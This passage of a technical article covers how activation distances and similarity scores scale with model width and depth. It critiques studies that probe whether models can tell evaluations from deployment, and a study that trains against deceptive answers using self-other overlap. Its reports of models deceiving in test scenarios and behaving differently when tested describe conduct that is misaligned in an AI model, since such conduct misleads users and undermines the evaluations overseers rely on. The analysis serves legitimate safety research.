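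*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proves that the differences MMD can detect depend on how fast N, the total number of activations in both sets, grows relative to d. If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only differences in the mean and the total variance. If N grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^1.5, it can also detect differences in covariance, but not differences that appear only in the third or higher moments. The results hold for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and for energy distance.

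At a width of 4,096, √d is 64 and d^1.5 is about 262,000. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but a study with a few hundred inputs probably lies between them. Whether it detects a change in covariance then depends on the size of the change. This fits Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's experiments, where MMD with the median bandwidth mostly missed a rotation until the sets were much larger.

Yan and Zhang assume that the variance along any single direction does not grow with the width. They give an example where this fails: if all coordinates are equally correlated with each other, one direction holds a fixed share of the total variance. Many real models have directions like that.

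### Effective dimension

The coordinates of real activations are correlated, and much of the variance often lies along a few directions. A common measure of how many directions matter is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = Tr(Σ)² / Tr(Σ²),

as *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines it. D equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction holds all of it. If one direction holds half the variance, D can't exceed 4 at any width. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions held 50–90% of the variance, D was therefore at most 8.

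For roughly Gaussian activations, D replaces d in several of the formulas above. The approximations get rough when D is very small.

| | Formula | D = 8,192 | D = 50 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between unrelated centred activations | 1/√D | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Spread of squared distances, relative to their average | √(2/D) | 1.6% | 20% | 63% |
| Spread of the squared centroid distance, relative to its floor | √(2/D) | 1.6% | 20% | 63% |

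With an effective dimension of 50, a cosine of 0.1 is less than one standard deviation from zero, whether the model has 768 coordinates or 8,192. The distances between activations also vary much more than they would with a much higher effective dimension, so MMD may detect differences beyond the mean and total variance even with few inputs. The power formula for centroid distances is less reliable here because its proof assumes that D grows without limit.

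The squared MMD changes as well. Suppose ten directions share all the variance equally and a prompt shifts the mean by one standard deviation along one of them. With h² equal to the total variance, the squared MMD is about 0.033 at any width, compared with 0.000045 for 8,192 equal directions. But if the prompt shifts the mean by one standard deviation along a direction with very little variance, the shift is tiny compared with h, and MMD will be close to zero even though D is small.

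The evidence on whether D grows with width is mixed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) split the residual stream into the part most closely tied to the next prediction and the rest. Across eight base models, D ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 in the first part and from 33 to 65 in the second, although the second part had thousands of available directions. D did not grow with width in either part. The prompts mattered more, since D in the first part rose from about 4 on one set of prompts to about 14 on another.

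*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) did find growth, but in the inner layers of the feed-forward blocks. In small models trained for the study, with 70 to 250 million parameters, doubling only the width of those layers raised the participation ratio by roughly a third to a half, with a lot of scatter. The two results concern different vectors, so both could be right.

Published values also use different definitions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a participation ratio below 5% of the layer width by about layer 10 of a 2-billion-parameter model. Its version of the ratio sums each coordinate's squared values without subtracting the mean. This version detects outlier coordinates well, but it changes when the space is rotated and isn't comparable with D.

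Small samples make D look smaller than it is, because n activations vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions. The estimate is roughly

1 / (1/D + 1/n).

With 100 activations, a true D of 5 gives an estimate of about 4.8, a D of 65 gives 39, and a D of 8,192 gives 99. An estimate close to the number of activations therefore shows only that the sample is too small. *Intention Collapse* (2026) checks for this by repeating the estimate with 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples. If the estimate keeps rising as examples are added, the researcher needs more data.

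### Similarity scores between models rise with width too

Comparisons between different models have a similar problem. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim proposed in 2024, holds that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that width and depth explain much of the evidence for it.

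Two unrelated matrices of independent random numbers, each with n rows (one per input) and d columns (the width), have a linear CKA of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.89 at 8,192. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed n, the CKA of two partly related Gaussian representations also approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the relation is.

For scores that compare neighbours, the average for unrelated models doesn't depend on width. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, for example, finds the k closest inputs to each input in both models and measures the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. For unrelated models it averages k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

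Gröger and colleagues correct a score s by calibrating it against chance:

1. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input is paired with a random other input, and recalculate the score.
2. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, while two large ones have a CKA of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.90. The calibrated scores are 0.27 and 0.30, so most of the difference in raw CKA is due to chance similarity.

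The team applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. For each pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, as the original study did. The table shows the correlation between that score and the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
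| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say the trend in CKA disappears, which is a little strong for the linear version, since a correlation of 0.45 remains. Calibration removed much of the trend with capability, but all 204 pairs stayed significantly more similar than chance.

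This calibration can't be applied directly to a distance between two prompt conditions, because it tests a different null hypothesis. Shuffling the rows estimates what the score would be if the two models' activations for the same input were unrelated. For a distance between sets, the null hypothesis should be that both sets come from the same distribution. Centroid distance and MMD ignore the order of the rows, so shuffling the rows of one set would never change the distance, and the p-value would always be 1. The shuffle has to exchange activations between the conditions, as in the permutation tests described earlier.

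### Deeper models offer more chances to find a large value

Studies often report the layer where a distance is largest. If the distances at different layers were independent noise, the largest would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in a model with 12 layers and 2.4 in one with 80. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another raises the expected maximum further, to about 2.6 standard deviations for two 12-layer models (144 pairs) and about 3.7 for two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs).

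Suppose the best layer is 2.6 standard deviations above chance. For a layer chosen in advance, the p-value is about 0.005. If the layers were independent, at least one would reach that value by chance in 5% of 12-layer models and 31% of 80-layer models.

Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, because each adds only a small change to the residual stream, so the true inflation is smaller than it would be for independent layers. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of layers ignores this correlation and can miss real effects. Gröger and colleagues instead repeat the search across layers inside the permutation test. For each permutation, they apply the same shuffle to every layer, which preserves the correlation between layers, and record the maximum. They then compare the observed maximum with these maxima.

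In their simulations, the highest raw CKA between layers of two unrelated synthetic models rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores in deeper models. Only taking the maximum first and then calibrating it removed the effect.

Depth may also change the activations themselves. Godey and colleagues passed random vectors through a single untrained transformer block, and the average cosine similarity between them was slightly higher at the output than at the input. Stacking more blocks could therefore increase anisotropy, although training may counteract this.

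### A procedure for comparing model sizes

The distance relative to its noise floor is a more useful basis for comparison than the raw distance. Suppose a prompt moves the mean by a squared distance equal to 1% of the total variance in both models. With 100 unpaired inputs per set and unit variances, the expected results are:

| | d = 768 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between centroids | 23 | 246 |
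| Noise floor | 15 | 164 |
| Squared distance divided by the floor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Excess over the floor, in standard deviations of the noise | 9.8 | 32 |

The ratio of 1.5 correctly shows that the shift is the same share of the variance. The last row shows only that the shift is easier to detect in the wide model. Standard deviations and p-values can therefore be used to test whether an effect exists, but not to rank models by its size.

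A comparison could go as follows:

1. **Use the same inputs.** Give both models the same questions and the same wordings of each prompt, and use the same n. The ratio to the floor grows with n even if the effect doesn't.
2. **Match relative depth.** Layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. Choose, for example, 12 evenly spaced depths in each model, so that the search also covers the same number of layers. Equal relative depth doesn't guarantee that the layers do the same work, so show the whole curve.
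3. **Calculate the distance and its floor at every chosen depth.** Estimate the floor from the neutral condition alone, using either its total variance or random halves. For MMD, set the bandwidth from separate neutral activations in each model. Report the total variance and D as well.
4. **Put the layer search inside the permutation test.** In each shuffle, use the same reassignment of labels at every layer. Express each layer's distance in standard deviations of its own shuffled values, since a raw maximum would mostly pick the layers with the longest activations. Then record the largest value and compare the observed maximum with these.
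5. **Compare the models' effect sizes, with uncertainty.** Resample the questions many times, using the same resampled questions for both models, and calculate the difference between their ratios each time.

The floor in step 3 shouldn't come from the shuffles in step 4, because the shuffled data still contain the prompt's effect. If a prompt moves every activation by the same vector v, swapping labels within questions gives an average squared distance of ‖v‖²/n. The ratio would then be n whatever the length of v, so a model with a small shift would get the same ratio as one with a large shift.

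When the sets are paired, the neutral floor overstates the noise in the observed distance. The researcher can subtract the smaller floor for paired data and then divide by the neutral floor, which keeps natural variation between questions as the common unit.

Control prompts provide a further check that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. The check is the ratio of how far the deceptive prompts move the centroid to how far irrelevant prompts of the same length move it. This ratio might be 2 in the small model and 3 in the large one, and any factor that stretches all distances within a model equally cancels out. The noise floor has to be subtracted from both squared distances first, or it will pull the ratio towards 1, especially in the model with the higher floor.

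## What studies across model sizes have found

Few published studies follow more than one or two steps of that procedure. As of late 2026, none seems to report the MMD between two prompt conditions in models of several sizes, and very few report a cosine distance or CKA. Most of the evidence comes from probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests. These probes are used to study evaluation awareness, which matters for safety because a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could behave better during a test than afterwards.

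### A reported power law for evaluation awareness

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, asked whether larger models separate the two kinds of prompt more clearly. They took their method from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, which studied only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

1. Run the model on 203 synthetic examples that contrast testing with deployment (ordinary use).
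2. At each layer, subtract the average deployment activation from the average testing activation, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Project the activations of 400 new prompts onto that direction, and average to get one score per prompt. The prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each one as testing or deployment.
4. Calculate the AUROC at each layer, and keep the layer where it is furthest from 0.5.

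The team reported that the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 grows as a power law with model size, across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence is thin. The paper gives a count of 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3 models, two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-OSS-20B. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model was an outlier. The text gives no exponent or confidence interval for the power law.

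The team left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because it was concerned that Qwen models had seen some test data during training. According to the appendix, the Qwen models didn't show the expected increase with size, so leaving them out made the trend look more general than it was. GPT-OSS-20B had a substantially higher peak with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

### A study that found no power law

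Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each SAD prompt came from a test. In the table, a relative depth of 1 is the last layer.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
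| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

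The best AUROC fell as the models got larger in Gemma 2, but went up and down in Qwen 2.5. With 400 prompts, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.07 between two models. The fall in Gemma 2 is much larger than that, but the gap between the two largest Qwen models isn't.

Manek also tested for contamination. Given the first 60% of a SAD question, none of the models completed it in a way that suggested memorisation, and the questions were harder for all of them to predict than similar ones from the same dataset. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, although the models could still have been trained on general discussions of AI testing.

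The best layer was near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, so it is available from early layers.

The result for the 14B Qwen model suggests a simpler explanation. Its best layer was the first of 48, and Manek recorded the input to each layer, before attention. If the layers are numbered as the paper describes, these activations are the embeddings of single tokens, which contain no information about the surrounding text. Manek calculated each direction at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", so the direction at this layer could only reflect the difference between those letters. It still separated testing from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, presumably because the two kinds of prompt use different words. Even if the numbering is off by one,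 only one layer had processed the text.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the main analysis | Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 |
| Sizes | 0.27B–70B | 0.5B–32B |
| Most sizes in one family | 5 | 6 |
| Score at each layer | Distance of the AUROC from 0.5 | AUROC |
| Layer reported | The one with the highest score | The one with the highest score |

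The main analyses have no model series in common. A trend line across families mixes the effect of size with everything else that differs between developers. Comparing sizes within one family avoids much of this.

The scores differ too. Suppose a model's activations give an AUROC of 0.25 at layer 5 and 0.70 at layer 20. Choosing the layer with the largest distance from 0.5 would give layer 5 and a score of 0.25, while choosing the layer with the highest AUROC would give layer 20 and a score of 0.70.

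The two teams agreed where they tested the same model, both finding that Qwen 2.5 32B peaks at layer 2. Chaudhary and colleagues, like Manek, also saw late peaks in other Qwen models. So they disagree mainly about which model families to include and what to conclude, rather than about the measurements.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on both claims, because it reports results of this kind of probe for 36 runs on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The best-layer scores average 0.724 for the 14 runs on models of up to 2B and 0.721 for the 14 runs on models of 7B or more. The runs show no sign of a power law in this range, although they can't rule out an increase between 14B and 70B.

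Four models appear in both Manek's study and that of Nayan and colleagues. The table uses the instruction-tuned versions from Nayan and colleagues. Layer numbers may differ by one between the two studies.

| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 at layer 6 | 0.860 at layer 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 at layer 12 | 0.696 at layer 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 at layer 23 | 0.687 at layer 22 |
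| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 at layer 41 | 0.707 at layer 4 |

The Llama results in the two studies match almost exactly. But the best layer in Gemma 2 9B is at opposite ends of the network in the two studies, and the AUROC rises from 2B to 9B in one and falls in the other. Nayan and colleagues also tested ten Gemma models on Devbunova's prompts, where the label can't be inferred from the layout. With these prompts, the best layer of Gemma 3 12B moved from 46 to 2 in the base version and from 16 to 47 in the instruction-tuned version. A shift in the best layer between two model sizes is therefore weak evidence that the larger model works differently.

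### What layer search adds

If the probe direction were uninformative, the AUROC for 400 prompts would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.029. If the layers were also independent, the largest distance from 0.5 across layers would average about 0.06 in a model with 18 layers and 0.08 in one with 80. This bias slightly favours deeper models but is too small to explain AUROCs of 0.75.

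The more serious problem is that an arbitrary direction can separate the SAD prompts well, because the two kinds of prompt differ in wording and subject. Across the 36 runs by Nayan and colleagues, the AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.53, and in 12 runs it was below 0.5. High scores at some layers must therefore occur alongside scores below 0.5 at others, which is hard to reconcile with a direction that consistently represents evaluation.

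The right control would be a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the 203 examples and repeats the layer search each time. Without it, neither the power law nor the shift in depth is well supported. The power law would probably fail this test, because it already disappears when other model families are included.

An AUROC of 0.7 here measures how well a direction from one dataset works on another, not how far apart the two sets are. When Nayan and colleagues trained a classifier directly on SAD activations, it kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out prompts. That is so close to the maximum that AUROC could hardly show a trend with model size for such a classifier.

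In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested how well it separated real user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, which ranged from 7B to 49B, and a control with random directions indicated that they don't explain this result. However, the benchmark questions and the user requests also differed in format.

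Training can also change the result when model size stays fixed. In two Olmo 3 models, AUROC rose significantly after the first stage of instruction training. The direction also changed, with a cosine of 0.72 between the base and trained directions in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts, instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. A size comparison should therefore use models from the same stage of training.

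### CKA with and without a system prompt

Usama and Chang come closest to comparing prompt conditions across sizes. For each model, they reported the share of layers in which a system prompt lowered CKA below 0.95.

| Family | Share of layers below 0.95, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B: 3.6%; 3B: 13.9%; 7B: 17.9%; 14B: 18.8%; 32B: 19.4%; 72B: 20.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 35.7%; 8B: 59.4%; 70B: 64.2% |
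| Gemma 2 | 2B: 46.2%; 9B: 45.2% |

As models get larger, the share levels off in Qwen 2.5, keeps rising in Llama 3 and stays flat in Gemma 2. Family matters more than size, since the smallest Llama model has a higher share than the largest Qwen model. The Llama models also differ in more than size, because the 8B model is Nemotron-Nano, a version that Nvidia modified.

Layer search doesn't affect this measure, because it counts layers instead of picking the best one. Width might affect it, because the tokens of a single question give few rows and thousands of columns. By the formula in the previous section, two unrelated random matrices with 20 rows have a CKA of about 0.987 at a width of 1,536 and 0.998 at 8,192, and both values would count as unchanged by the prompt. Real activations have a much lower effective dimension, so the bias is smaller, but it probably hides more of the prompt's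 effect in wider models. The rise in Llama goes against this bias and would probably remain after a correction, but the levelling off in Qwen might not.

The choice of measure could also change the trend. On the same activations, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance but only 0.03 with cosine similarity.

### Cosine distance and prompt length

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured the cosine distance between activations under different prompt conditions in 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the position where the model gives its answer. The models sorted Ukrainian news texts into seven topics, with either no examples or several worked examples in the prompt. Because the examples made the prompt five to eight times longer, a control condition replaced them with random text of the same length.

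| Model | Distance with examples | Distance with random text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 |

In Qwen3, the distance halves between the 8B and 32B models. After subtracting the effect of random text, it still falls by more than a third, so prompt length explains only part of the decline. In Llama 3.3 70B, random text accounts for 79% of the distance. The abstract gives this share as 40–79%, but the paper's figures range from 11% to 79%, and only three of the 12 models are above 40%.

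The control also changed the main conclusion. The total distance didn't predict whether the examples improved accuracy (correlation 0.20), but the difference in the last column did, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models. Without Granite 8B, the rank correlation falls to 0.50.

The decline in Qwen3 could come from a longer shared mean vector rather than from examples having less effect on larger models. Dividing each distance by the average cosine distance between unrelated texts in the same model would test this. The definition of the distance specifies a token position but not a layer, so we can't tell whether the values come from comparable depths. The random text is not a pure control for length, because it also differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar.

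Kwon and colleagues made the only other comparison of this kind, but their correlations at 7B and 14B are too imprecise to show a trend.

### How tree-like a prompt's activations are

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, asked a different question about size. They tested whether the distances between the tokens of a prompt resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points a, b, c and d can be split into two pairs in three ways, which gives three sums of distances:

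d(a,b) + d(c,d), d(a,c) + d(b,d), d(a,d) + d(b,c)

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The measure δ is half the difference between them, and dividing it by the largest distance in the set gives δ_rel. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the sums are 2, 4 and 4, so δ is 0. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41 and δ_rel is 0.293.

All four points are tokens from the same prompt, at the same layer, so the measure describes the shape of one set of activations, not the distance between sets from different prompts. Two prompts could produce sets that are far apart but have the same δ_rel.

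The team measured ten models on maths, code, common-sense and truthfulness questions. They compared sizes within two Qwen 2.5 series, using the last layer.

| Comparison | Result for δ_rel |
|---|---|
| 1.5B to 7B, base models | −0.029 |
| 1.5B to 7B, maths models | +0.035 |
| Six models of 7B or 8B | 0.429 to 0.633 |
| Four subjects, base 7B model | 0.549 to 0.676 |
| Middle layers to last layer, base 7B model | About 0.995, falling to between 0.549 and 0.676 |

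Model size had a much weaker effect than family, subject or layer, and its direction varied. In the base models, going from 1.5B to 7B raised δ_rel for maths and code and lowered it for the other two subjects.

However, these values can't come from the formula in the paper. The team used Euclidean distances, for which Ptolemy's inequality limits δ_rel to 0.293, the value for a square. Even doubling the ratio would raise the limit only to 0.586. The calculation must therefore have differed from the description, and even the comparisons between models are uncertain until the discrepancy is resolved.

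Differences in width could distort the comparison between the two Qwen sizes. In a wide space, unrelated points are almost equally far apart, which makes all three distance sums nearly equal and δ nearly zero. A wider model could therefore look more tree-like without representing any hierarchy. Computing δ for random vectors with the same covariance as the activations would show how much of the result comes from this effect. Layer search and depth are not a problem, because the comparison uses the last layer and both models have 28 layers.

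### Self-other overlap: a distance as a training target

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to reduce the distance between their activations under two prompt conditions. The idea comes from empathy research that links altruism to similar brain responses to oneself and to others. The team wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they refer to. One gives the model the goal of stealing an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other gives that goal to a man called Bob and asks which room the model would suggest to him.

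If a_self and a_other are the outputs of one attention layer for the two prompts, the training loss is their mean squared difference, which for vectors with d coordinates is

‖a_self − a_other‖² / d

The team used layer 19 in Mistral 7B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys 78B. For each model, they trained a small number of added weights to lower this loss, using five random seeds.

To test behaviour, they told the model that it wanted to steal an expensive object, and that Bob also wanted the object and was asking where it was. They counted it as deception if the model sent Bob to the room with the cheap object. They also tried two other scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room.

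| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest instead of training | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Mean squared difference over all feed-forward layers | 0.107 to 0.078 | 0.527 to 0.527 | 0.593 to 0.315 |
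| General ability (MT-Bench score) | 7.26 to 7.30 | 8.81 to 8.40 | 8.96 to 8.50 |

Deception fell sharply in all three models, and the two larger ones generalised much better to the new scenarios. That difference can't be attributed to size, because the team tested only one model of each size, each from a different developer, and chose the layer and training settings separately for each model.

The starting distances are not comparable either. Dividing by d removes the direct effect of width, but doubling the length of every activation would still quadruple the mean squared difference. The values of 0.107 and 0.593 therefore don't show that the 78B model distinguishes itself from others more strongly than the 7B model does. Dividing by the average squared length of the activations would make the comparison fairer. It would also show whether training brought the activations under the two conditions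 closer together or just made them shorter, which also lowers the loss.

The change in distance doesn't correspond well to the change in behaviour. In Gemma, deception fell by 91 percentage points while the average difference over the feed-forward layers stayed the same. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

It is also unclear whether the models became more honest. The training encourages a model to answer Bob as it would answer itself, and in these scenarios that is also the honest answer. The models could still tell their own view from Bob's, since they correctly reported where Bob thought an object was in 95–100% of cases. A stricter test would have Bob ask for a different object from the one the model wants. The model would then name the wrong room if it treated Bob like itself instead of answering honestly.
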